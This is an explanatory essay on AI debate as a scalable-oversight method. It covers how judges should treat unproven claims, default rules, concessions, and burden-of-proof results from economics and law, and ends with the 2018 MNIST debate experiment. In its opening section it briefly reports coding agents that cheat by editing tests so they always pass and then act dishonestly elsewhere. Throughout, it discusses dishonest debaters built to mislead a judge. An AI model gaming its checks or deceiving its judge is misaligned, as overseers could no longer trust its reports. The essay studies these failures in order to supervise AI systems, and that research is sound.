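# AI debate with a human judge: conceding, unverified claims and who wins when the judge is unsure

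## The debate game and what a judge can know about a claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, who is either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the winner. Developers use that verdict as the reward when they train the debaters. Because exactly one debater can win, the rules must specify who gets the reward when the judge cannot tell whether a disputed statement is true, and what happens to a debater who concedes a point.

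### Why people want help with supervision

Much of the training of current AI models relies on ratings: a person or another model scores what the system produced, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the debate proposal, gives early examples of where rating might fail, including an agent working on computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person watching either one may not understand what it is doing.

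*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one. The person who set the task would not want this but may never have said so, and the finished paper may not reveal it. Bad ratings can also do harm beyond the task being rated. Coding agents trained in slightly faulty environments often learn to cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and Li and colleagues cite cases where such models later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

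Collecting more ratings of the same kind is not an easy fix. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on tasks no program can check, human labels are expensive and developers usually collect them before training. They add that labels from AI raters vary in quality and become unreliable when the model in training optimizes against them.

Mathematicians ran into the checking problem after OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. It also revised 14 more. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), on the news site Retraction Watch, quoted Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, who expected more errors to turn up.

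Debate is an attempt to have an AI system checked by another that is just as capable. OpenAI compared it to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors know less than either expert but may still be able to tell which has the better argument, because each expert has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing".

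Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. The first debater, Alice, says Alaska. The second, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about passport processing times, which the judge can probably assess without comparing the two destinations in every respect.

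The narrowing can go much further. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can test one number at a time but cannot count them all. Alice states the total and the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the whole. If the full total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after about twenty splits a single number remains, which the judge tests. The judge has done about twenty additions and one primality test. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

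The debates serve to train the debaters. Once the debaters have learned from enough verdicts, developers can ask one of them a question and use its opening answer without running a debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the training debates in place of a person.

### Zero-sum reward and equilibrium

The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If a win is worth one point, the payoffs are:

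- The judge picks Alice: Alice +1, Bob −1.
- The judge picks Bob: Alice −1, Bob +1.

The two debaters can never both prefer one verdict to another, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Informing the judge benefits a debater only to the extent that it helps that debater win.

Some experiments instead give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is training on an AI model's ratings; reward hacking is learning to exploit the rater's errors.) The model played both solver and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change which strategies are best.

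An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each debater, where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Alice habitually tells a certain lie and Bob habitually lets it pass. If Bob could win by exposing the lie, he would do better by changing his strategy, so this pair is not an equilibrium. Once he does change, Alice does better by dropping the lie. Training rewards both changes, so enough training should bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, and the designer wants them to be honest at that point.

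*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the UK government's AI Security Institute, turns this into two requirements. At equilibrium, no dishonest answer may earn a higher reward than an honest one, and debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach that equilibrium. Li and colleagues aim for something stronger. They want honesty to be what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning that the debater on the right side of the question always, or very nearly always, wins by playing honestly, whatever the other debater does.

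Both aims depend on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. The intuition is that a lie has to fit with everything around it, so each cover story gives the opponent something new to attack. In informal games at OpenAI, two people argued over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. In OpenAI's example of a typical game, the honest player points to the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of a thin strip of the picture.

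The hypothesis could still fail if the honest debater can't find the refutation or the judge can't follow it. OpenAI warned in 2018 that a debate isn't guaranteed to end in correct statements and that people might be poor judges. By October 2026, the evidence was encouraging for human judges and mixed for weaker AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it.

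### Verified, refuted and undecided

Alice tosses a coin, both debaters look at it, and she covers it with her hand. She tells the judge that it landed heads. If she lifts her hand and the judge sees heads, her claim is verified. If the judge sees tails, the claim is refuted. If she keeps the coin covered, the claim is undecided, meaning that nobody has shown the judge whether it is true or false.

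Irving and colleagues mention a coin flip whose result nobody reveals as a case where debate is useless. Alice can give the same speech whether she saw heads or tails, and so can Bob, so their speeches don't help the judge tell which it was.

"Undecided" describes the judge's position, since the coin has already landed and both debaters know which way. A claim can be undecided without the odds being even. A judge who knows that the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten can reasonably have a credence of 0.9 in Alice's claim (credence is the probability a person gives to a statement), and the claim is still undecided. A judge can also feel sure of a claim without having verified it. After hearing only "Alaska" and "Bali", a judge may be certain that Bali is the better choice because they haven't thought of the passport.

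Few undecided claims are as hard to settle as the one about the coin. More often, the evidence exists but the judge lacks the time or expertise to assess it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, from early November 2026, describes OpenAI's 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework underlying much of modern physics, has a firm mathematical footing. OpenAI had given the proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. The claim was undecided for a mathematician outside the committee, who could not read the proof, but it might already have been verified for someone who had worked through all of it.

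"Alice has not shown that the coin landed heads" and "Bob has shown that it did not" are different statements. The first holds whether the claim is undecided or refuted. The main dispute about judging under uncertainty is whether a verdict should treat undecided and refuted claims alike.

### Every debate has a default rule

The claimant is the debater who made a given statement, and the opponent is the other debater. When the statement decides the debate, the claimant should win if it is verified and the opponent should win if it is refuted. These are the only two verdicts, so there is no separate one for a claim that is neither verified nor refuted.

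The mathematical models of debate do not have this difficulty because their judges have no option to answer "cannot tell". Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that outputs one bit, true or false, and Li and colleagues represent human judgment as a function that returns 0 or 1. A person who has to name a winner may be unable to tell and must pick someone anyway.

Suppose this judge has no instructions for undecided claims. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the claimant when the claim is undecided. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the claimant's average reward on undecided claims is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and the opponent's is 1 − *p*. A judge who is easily impressed by confident speakers has a high *p*, a sceptical judge has a low one, and a judge who guesses at random has a *p* of one half. The debaters will learn to adapt to whatever value *p*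 has, so it acts as the debate's default rule even if nobody has written it down. Discarding undecided debates also sets a rule, because neither debater then gains on the other, which is the same result as a tie.

The simplest defaults differ only in the last column of this table, which gives the claimant's reward. The opponent receives the remainder.

| Default rule | Claim verified | Claim refuted | Claim undecided |
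|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant wins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward split, or set by the judge's credence | 1 | 0 | ½, or the credence |

When the coin under Alice's hand is fair, both versions of the last rule give each debater ½. For the weighted coin, a judge who scores the debaters by credence gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1.

Researchers have used opposite defaults. In the classic debate protocols, Buhl and colleagues note, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the other's argument loses, so the claimant wins. Kenton and colleagues used the reverse default for one kind of claim. They instructed their judge to mark a solution incorrect if the solver relies on an advanced outside theorem without proving it in full, even if the theorem is true. They also warned the judge that the solver might cite results that do not exist. For other doubtful steps, the judge chooses between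 two names with no guidance on what to do when unsure, so *p* depends on the judge model's habits. Each vote goes entirely to one side, but the reward averages eight votes, so a judge that wavers between votes splits the reward.

The first two rules also require someone to decide who the claimant is. Alice says heads and Bob says tails, so both have made a claim, and they cannot both win under "claimant wins". In the DeepMind experiment the roles are clear because the solver makes the claim and the critic opposes it. In the 2018 game each debater is the claimant for their own statements and the opponent for the other's, so the roles can change from one line to the next.

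### Conceding a point

A debater concedes by resigning, accepting an objection or dropping a position. Under a concession rule, a debater who concedes loses the point, or loses the whole debate if the rule is strict.

A debater's concession is separate from the judge's uncertainty, and either can occur without the other. Suppose Alice, with her hand still over the coin, says that it was tails after all. The judge has seen no more of the coin than before, but Bob wins the point and the default rule doesn't apply. If Alice instead stands by heads, Bob stands by tails and the coin stays covered, nobody has conceded anything, and the default rule decides who wins the point. A judge who rules against Alice in this second case because she "failed to make her point" is treating a claim she defended as one she withdrew. A debater may also concede a true claim by mistake because they couldn't think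 of the answer to an objection.

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for their critic, which differ on whether it should concede. One tells the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm the solution if it is correct. The other tells a critic who finds no error not to suggest that the solution is correct, because mistakes are hard to isolate and the critic may have missed one. It should instead point the judge to the part of the solution that most needs attention. This lets an unsure critic share its doubt with the judge without conceding. The honest broker instructions don't offer that option, and if the critic's confirmation persuades the judge on all eight votes, its reward is zero.

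## What a judge should infer from an unproven claim: theory from 1986 to 2004

If Alice keeps the coin covered and neither debater concedes, the judge still has to decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The judge has reason to suspect tails if Alice could easily have lifted her hand, but can infer nothing from the covered coin if the rules forbade her to lift it.

### The odds that an undecided claim is true

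Suppose a judge hears 200 debates, each about a different claim, and half of the claims are true. Let *v* be the chance that the judge verifies a true claim, and *r* the chance that the judge refutes a false one. For simplicity, the judge never verifies a false claim or refutes a true one, so the remaining claims are undecided. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the judge verifies 30 of 100 true claims (*v* = 0.3) and refutes 80 of 100 false ones (*r* = 0.8). That leaves 70 true claims and 20 false ones undecided, so an undecided claim has about a 78% chance of being true. The judge should believe it more than before the debate, when the chance was 50%.

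If *v* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, then 10 true claims and 80 false ones stay undecided, so the chance that an undecided claim is true falls to about 11%.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A true claim stays undecided with probability 1 − *v* and a false one with probability 1 − *r*, so

odds of truth afterwards = odds of truth before × (1 − *v*) / (1 − *r*).

An undecided result therefore counts against the claimant only when *v* is greater than *r*. When the two are equal, the result should not change the judge's belief. This is true of the coin that nobody can uncover, where both chances are zero.

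A result can count against a claim without making it probably false. If the judge starts with a credence of 0.9, *v* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, the odds drop from nine to one to 1.125 to one, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be true than false.

Which chance is larger depends a good deal on the kind of claim. "This thousand-page proof contains no error" is hard to verify even if it's true, but if it's false, the opponent may only have to point to one line. With "There is an error in this proof", a claimant who is right can usually show the error, but an opponent who is right can hardly show that there is none. So if neither debater proves their case, the judge should become more confident in the first claim and less confident in the second. The judge also needs a rough idea of *v* and *r*, which developers could estimate from debates on questions whose answers they already know.

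### The argument from ignorance

An "argument from ignorance" treats the lack of a proof as proof of the opposite. Walton's *Burden of Proof* discusses it as one of three traditional fallacies related to the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence or lose. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes a blunt version from Gaskins, who thought public debate increasingly relied on it: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". The reverse, "you are wrong, because you cannot prove that you are right", has the same fault. Each speaker considers only one of the two chances. The argument Gaskins describes needs a high *r*, because surviving an attack means little if the attack would probably have failed anyway.

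The inference is sound when a search would probably have turned up the missing evidence. A traveller who looks for Bali on an airport's departure board and doesn't find it can conclude that no flight leaves for Bali soon. The board would almost certainly list such a flight if there were one, so *v* is close to one, and airports don't list flights that don't exist, so *r* is close to zero. A judge who has given a debater two short turns to prove a difficult theorem has searched far less thoroughly.

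Courts have to rule whether or not they have learned the truth. Gaskins called the burden of proof "the law's response to ignorance", meaning a rule for drawing inferences from a lack of knowledge, and complained that skilful advocates exploit it. A court can also apply the rule without drawing the inference, by dismissing a claim for lack of evidence while still thinking it quite likely true. It then needs a separate justification for letting its doubt hurt one party in particular, and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, thought that earlier work had not explained this convincingly.

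### The sceptical judge

Economists study these inferences in persuasion games, in which people who know the facts try to influence a decision-maker who does not. Economists usually assume that the informed people may withhold information but can't lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's definition of a verifiable message as a set of possible states of the world that must include the true one. A car seller whose inspection report gives three stars may say "three stars", "at least two stars" or nothing, but may not say "four or five".

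Suppose the buyer of a car knows that the seller has a report rating it from one to five stars. A seller with five stars shows the report. A buyer who sees no report can therefore rule out five, so a seller with four stars also does better by showing it than by letting the buyer think the car might be worse. The same reasoning applies to three stars and then two, until only a seller with one star has nothing to gain by showing the report. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer learns the truth by assuming the lowest rating consistent with what the seller has said, and so takes "at least two stars" to mean exactly two.

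Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such a decision-maker also needs competing informants. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows both which variables matter and what the informants want. The car buyer meets these conditions, knowing what the report covers and that every seller wants a high price. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not always enough. But when the informants' interests are opposed strongly enough, competition can reduce or remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking.

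That last case is the encouraging one for AI debate, because in a zero-sum game any fact that hurts Alice's case helps Bob's. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition for full revelation in Milgrom and Roberts's games is that at least one informant wants the true state known, whatever it is. A judge who doesn't think to ask about the passport can rely on the debater who gains by mentioning it to bring it up.

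If presenting evidence is costly, though, adding informants can leave the decision-maker worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found conditions under which each informant then reveals less when others reveal more.

The sceptical judge's reasoning depends on the claimant being able to prove a true claim. This sets *v* to one in the odds, so an undecided claim must be false. Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, traces the full-revelation results to the assumption that the informed party always has some information to show. Without that assumption, silence can mean either that the party is hiding something or that it has nothing to show. An AI debater may also have a correct argument that the judge can't follow. If most true claims rest on such arguments, a judge who assumes the worst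 will reject most true claims.

### When a party may have nothing to show

Hyun Song Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) drops the assumption that the judge knows what the parties know. In its model, an arbitrator has to decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each party may hold several pieces of evidence, each showing that the correct sum is above or below a certain figure. The parties can't forge evidence, but they can withhold it, and the arbitrator can't check how much they hold. Shin concluded that the unravelling argument then "has no force". In the equilibrium he found, each party reports only the evidence that favours it. The arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule, which depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

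Shin's later paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties gives strictly better results, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because an arbitrator who places the burden of proof well can learn something from contests that look inconclusive.

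Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, conclude that the burden of proof should tend to fall on the better-informed party when, for instance, a patient sues a doctor for negligence. In their model, both sides have a basic file of evidence, and each may also hold a second file that neither can forge. If nobody submits the second file, the court has to consider who would have done so.

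In their worked example, one version of the basic file is about 1.7 times as likely to turn up if the doctor was careless as if the doctor was careful. The court's reading of that file, when it arrives alone, depends on each side's chance of holding the second one:

| Doctor's chance | Patient's chance | Ratio in favour of carelessness | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | about 1.7 | Patient |
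| 60% | 80% | about 0.95 | Doctor |
| 80% | 60% | about 3 | Patient |

The odds formula gives much the same answer. If the doctor's claim is "I took proper care" and, for simplicity, the second file always reveals the truth, then *v* is the doctor's chance of having that file and *r* is the patient's. With 80% for the doctor and 60% for the patient, the missing file multiplies the odds of proper care by 0.2/0.4, which halves them. If the two chances are swapped, the odds double.

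Demougin and Fluet wanted rules that give doctors the strongest incentive to take care, so their court starts from even odds and ignores the doctor's reputation. A debate judge who only wants to be right about the case at hand should instead use whatever prior knowledge is available.

They also found that a court's presumptions can sustain themselves when submitting evidence costs something and both sides are likely to hold the second file. If the court presumes carelessness, a doctor with a good second file will produce it, so a doctor who produces nothing looks guilty. If the court presumes care, the doctor has no reason to go to the trouble, and the missing file says little about what happened. This means that *v* and *r* are partly a product of the default rule. (The rule also affects which claims debaters choose to make, the subject of a dispute among debate researchers in 2020.)

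Demougin and Fluet's remedy is for the judge to warn a party before ruling. Under German civil procedure, a judge may tell a party that it is likely to lose unless it brings more convincing evidence. If such warnings are binding, only one equilibrium remains in their model, the one that best deters carelessness. When a party still produces nothing after a warning, the court can infer more from its silence than if the party had not known that more evidence was needed.

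### Judges who can hear or check very little

A judge may also lack time. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagined five facts, each favouring one of two debaters. The debater with at least three facts ought to win. Both debaters know all five, and each can prove any fact in their own favour but can't lie. The judge has time for only two arguments. The facts can fall in 32 ways, and the best rule for the debate is the one that leads to the wrong winner in the fewest of them.

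If Alice alone presents two arguments, the best rule leads to four mistakes. If both debaters each present one argument at the same time, it leads to five. Letting Alice present one argument and Bob answer it reduces this to three, but only under a rule that looks odd at first. When Alice proves fact 1, Bob can successfully answer only with fact 2. If he answers with fact 3, Alice wins, even though fact 3 matters just as much to the decision. She also wins if she opens with fact 3 and Bob answers with fact 1. So the best rule does not treat the two sides alike, even when their evidence is equally good.

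This is because Bob would have used fact 2 if he could, so by answering with fact 3 he in effect admits that fact 2 favours Alice. In one equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the probability that Alice deserves to win is 0.75 after Bob answers with fact 3, but only 0.2 after he answers with fact 2. People seem to reason a little like this. When the economists asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report about Tuesday's television, about 69% preferred to cite the report on Wednesday over an equally favourable one on Thursday.

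The mistakes disappear if Alice may make claims without proving them. She names three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he proves that one of them favours him. Alice therefore wins exactly when all three claims are true. The judge accepts every claim that the opponent doesn't refute, and this rule makes no mistakes because *r* is one. If Bob could prove his point to the judge only half the time, half of Alice's dishonest lists would succeed.

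Concessions can serve the same purpose. In another version with no mistakes, Alice either proves a fact in her favour or concedes one that favours Bob, and her choice determines which facts Bob may use in reply. Suppose facts 1, 2 and 4 favour Alice. If she concedes fact 5, the rules require Bob to prove that fact 1, 2 or 4 favours him. He can't, so Alice wins, whereas a strict concession rule would have made her lose.

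Both designs still assume that Bob can prove what he knows. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a 1995 model by Lipman and Seppi that requires less. In that model, a small amount of provability is enough for an equilibrium in which the judge believes one particular party unless someone refutes that party's claim.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein turned to a single speaker who is free to lie. A job applicant says that two earlier jobs both went well. The employer wants to hire only if that's true, but has time to call only one of the two previous employers. One call can't confirm the whole story, so *v* is zero. But if the employer picks whom to call at random, the call exposes a false story at least half the time, so *r* is at least one half, and passing the check at least doubles the odds that the story is true.

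Let *d* be the share of applicants whose story is true. Rejecting everyone is a mistake with probability *d*. Hiring everyone whose story survives a random call is a mistake with probability at most (1 − *d*)/2. These two values are equal at *d* = 1/3, so the employer does better to hire applicants whose stories survive the call whenever more than a third of all applicants are telling the truth. The better of the two policies is wrong at most a third of the time.

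Another of their examples concerns a judge who can examine only one of two witness statements. Suppose each statement could take any of ten forms, all equally likely. A lawyer claims that the statements contradict each other and reports what each contains. The claim is true in 90 cases out of 100, and a judge who checks one statement at random is wrong in only 5% of cases. If the lawyer instead claims that the statements agree, that is true in just 10 cases out of 100. A judge who checks one at random would then be wrong in 45% of cases. The judge does best to reject the claim without checking anything, and is then wrong in only 10%.

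## The 2018 proposal: resigning, changing an answer and admitting ignorance

The judges in Glazer and Rubinstein's models follow rules that a mathematician can work out in advance, but Irving and colleagues needed rules that an ordinary person could apply to an argument in plain language. They explained what should happen when a debater gives up, changes their answer or argues that the debate can't settle the question, but gave no separate rule for a claim that both debaters keep defending and the judge cannot decide.

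### When a debate stops

In the holiday example, Bob answers Alice's objection about the passport by mentioning the expedited service. The debate continues until one debater resigns. Debaters should resign when they decide that nothing more they could say would change the judge's mind.

Irving and colleagues let the debaters decide when to end the debate, because only the debaters know what is left to say. The judge's confidence has no bearing on when to stop, since the next statement could still overturn the verdict.

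A debater who resigns therefore shows the judge what it expects the judge to think, which is some evidence about the truth but not proof. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) retells the holiday debate and adds an ending in which Bali wins because the debater arguing for Alaska can't think of another point, though a better debater might have.

A debater also gains nothing by resigning, since the score is the same as for losing the verdict. A debater with even a slim chance of winning therefore does better to keep arguing until the statements run out. Irving and colleagues compared this with Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that will probably worsen the final score but could still win the game. In a debate, the equivalent might be a misleading argument. They suggested letting the judge give Alice any score *a* between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving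 −*a*. A gamble that usually backfires would then lower the debater's score on average.

### Why switching to Hawaii loses

Suppose Alice had answered Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues would have the judge pick Bob, even if Hawaii is the best of the three destinations. Alice opened by claiming that Alaska was the best choice, so Bob only had to name somewhere better, and her switch to Hawaii doesn't dispute that Bali is better than Alaska. The verdict lowers the reward for opening with Alaska, so that after enough training Alice would open with Hawaii. It doesn't mean that the traveller should go to Bali.

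The rule also keeps debates short. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, temperatures, the time of year and much else, while a debate follows a single line of argument. In another line that Irving and Askell sketched, one debater says Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says Alaska is warm in summer, and the second replies that it's January. A judge who heard only about passports can still learn something about how the argument over heat would have gone, because a skilled debater would have argued about heat if that had offered a better chance of winning. If debaters could drop a losing argument and try another without penalty, the judge would have to hear them all.

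Irving and colleagues accepted that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. They were interested in the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. Earlier in training, Alice may discover halfway through a debate that Alaska was a mistake. Admitting it costs her the debate, so she has a reason to go on defending Alaska. One variation they considered uses a separate agent for each statement, so that the seventh Alice has no stake in a lie told by the second. The judge would then have to rate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner. (Whether to pay debaters for conceding, which would make the game non-zero-sum, became a matter of dispute in 2020.)

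In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagree about an expert-level question look for the point their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. Weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, in which neither model could change its answer. This is a reason to doubt that fixed positions help a weak judge. However, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas the 2018 rules have to work for debaters who care only about winning. The models in the 2026 paper could also switch only to each other's answers, not to a third answer.

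### One flaw is enough

In competitive debating, judges penalize a speaker who leaves an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues dropped the requirement to answer every argument. If Bob exposes a flaw in one of Alice's arguments, he wins, however many others she made. He can therefore focus on her weakest argument, and Alice has a reason not to add doubtful claims to a good case.

Alice must not be able to evade a rebuttal by disputing something else. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't now attack the theorem, because by calling the lemma the first mistake she accepted everything before it. She has to dispute the step from the theorem to the lemma, which the debaters can break down until the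 judge can check it.

Human judges may find the one-flaw rule hard to follow. If Alice makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Bob shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to side with Alice. The rule also works poorly for cases built from many uncertain pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters in such cases state how confident they are in each point, so that an attack on a weak point succeeds only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. For example, if Alice gives good weather a 60% chance, Bob can't win by showing that it might rain.

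In all these cases, Bob has to demonstrate the flaw. The rule gives the judge no guidance when Bob has only made one of Alice's points look doubtful.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take more statements than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits this, so that debaters would not have to bluff. The debater would also have to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise debaters could plead ignorance on every question.

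On the holiday question, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that she could not counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it.

A more exact example is a debate about who wins a board game with best play. The debate allows 100 steps, each of which can be a move. Alice says the game will last too long to settle in 100 steps. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim fails. If he doesn't, she has shown that the outcome depends on positions too far ahead for the debate to reach.

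When Alice succeeds, the judge accepts her claim that the debate is too short to settle who wins the game, and that question stays open. The judge can check the claim by counting moves, but the check is reliable only if Bob plays well. If he misses a quick win, the judge will reward Alice for an unjustified claim.

To succeed, Alice has to show that Bob can avoid a long game only by giving up the result he is arguing for. It isn't enough to point out that long games are possible. Professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>. Such games don't affect the answer if the player with the winning position can avoid them.

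Irving and colleagues warned that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice answers confidently when she should admit ignorance and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

Irving and Askell also allowed for ties. They expected many between strong debaters because, if honesty wins, a debater who disagrees with a true answer loses, so both will tend to give that answer. These ties come from agreement, so they don't help a judge whose debaters disagree to the end. For questions that people can't judge reliably, Irving and Askell recommended giving up. Developers could train judges to recognize the limits of their judgment, and prevent AI systems from pretending to answer.

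### The pixel that Bob keeps

In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, each debater may reveal only one pixel of the hidden picture during the debate, and may lie about everything else. Irving and colleagues argued that this limit isn't serious. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If this is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. By not revealing it, he concedes that she is right, and she can go on to describe another pixel. So the judge may accept a series of claims about colours without seeing any of the pixels.

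This works because Bob sees the picture, can reveal any pixel and would win by exposing a lie. The chance *r* that he refutes a false claim about one pixel's colour is therefore close to one. The chance is much lower if the claim is that a pale streak is a whisker, because a single pixel is unlikely to disprove that. Bob may then choose not to reveal a pixel without conceding that the claim is true.

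Irving and Askell's sample game ends with one player explicitly resigning. The first player says the picture shows a dog with a long, floppy ear, and the second says the same thing is a cat's pointed ear. The first points to bricks where the cat's head should be. The second says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The first replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the whole area is one colour. The second player then resigns.

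The honest player usually won these informal games, but people find it hard to invent a consistent picture quickly, and an AI system may not have that difficulty. Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fairer to the liar.

### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper contained one experiment with machines in all three roles. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognize a digit from a few bright pixels picked at random. The network was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then used it as the judge, with no further training.

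The two debaters saw the whole digit. One had to be honest and the other had to lie. They took turns revealing bright pixels, which they couldn't fake, until the judge had four or six pixels. A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' moves, running 10,000 simulations against the judge for each move.

Irving and colleagues tried the game with and without making the liar commit to a lie. When the liar had to commit, it named a false digit at the start, and the judge compared its scores for that digit and the true one. The liar got credit for a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Without commitment, the judge picked the most likely of all ten digits, and any wrong pick counted as a win for the liar.

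| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, no committed lie | Honest debater wins, committed lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a false answer in advance raised the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. Irving and colleagues concluded that liars do much better when they can adapt the lie to earlier moves. The honest debater also gains from knowing which lie to refute. If the digit is a 5 and the liar has claimed a 6, the honest debater can look for pixels that rule out a 6 and ignore the other eight digits.

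The gap may reflect both the liar's skill at adapting and the judge's own confusion. Suppose the liar tries to make a 5 look like a 6, and the judge guesses 8. Without commitment, the liar wins even though the judge didn't believe the intended lie. The experiment doesn't show how many of the liar's extra wins happened this way. It also didn't test concessions, because debaters who had committed to an answer couldn't withdraw it. The results therefore measure the effect of fixing an answer in advance, not of punishing a debater who changes it.

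With commitment, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought the ban on revealing dark pixels was the likely reason. A dark spot where an 8 would be bright proves that a digit isn't an 8, but the rules didn't let the honest debater show the judge such a spot, even though it knew the spot was there.

### A judge who always reaches a verdict

Irving and colleagues also asked which questions debate could, in theory, help a judge answer. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may give it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, which contains P. Further rounds of reply let it answer harder questions, and if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length,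 optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can win a board game with a limited number of turns. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, though Li and colleagues note that later protocols relaxed this requirement. It also assumes that the judge always reaches a correct verdict after the last step, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing a default rule for when the judge is unsure.

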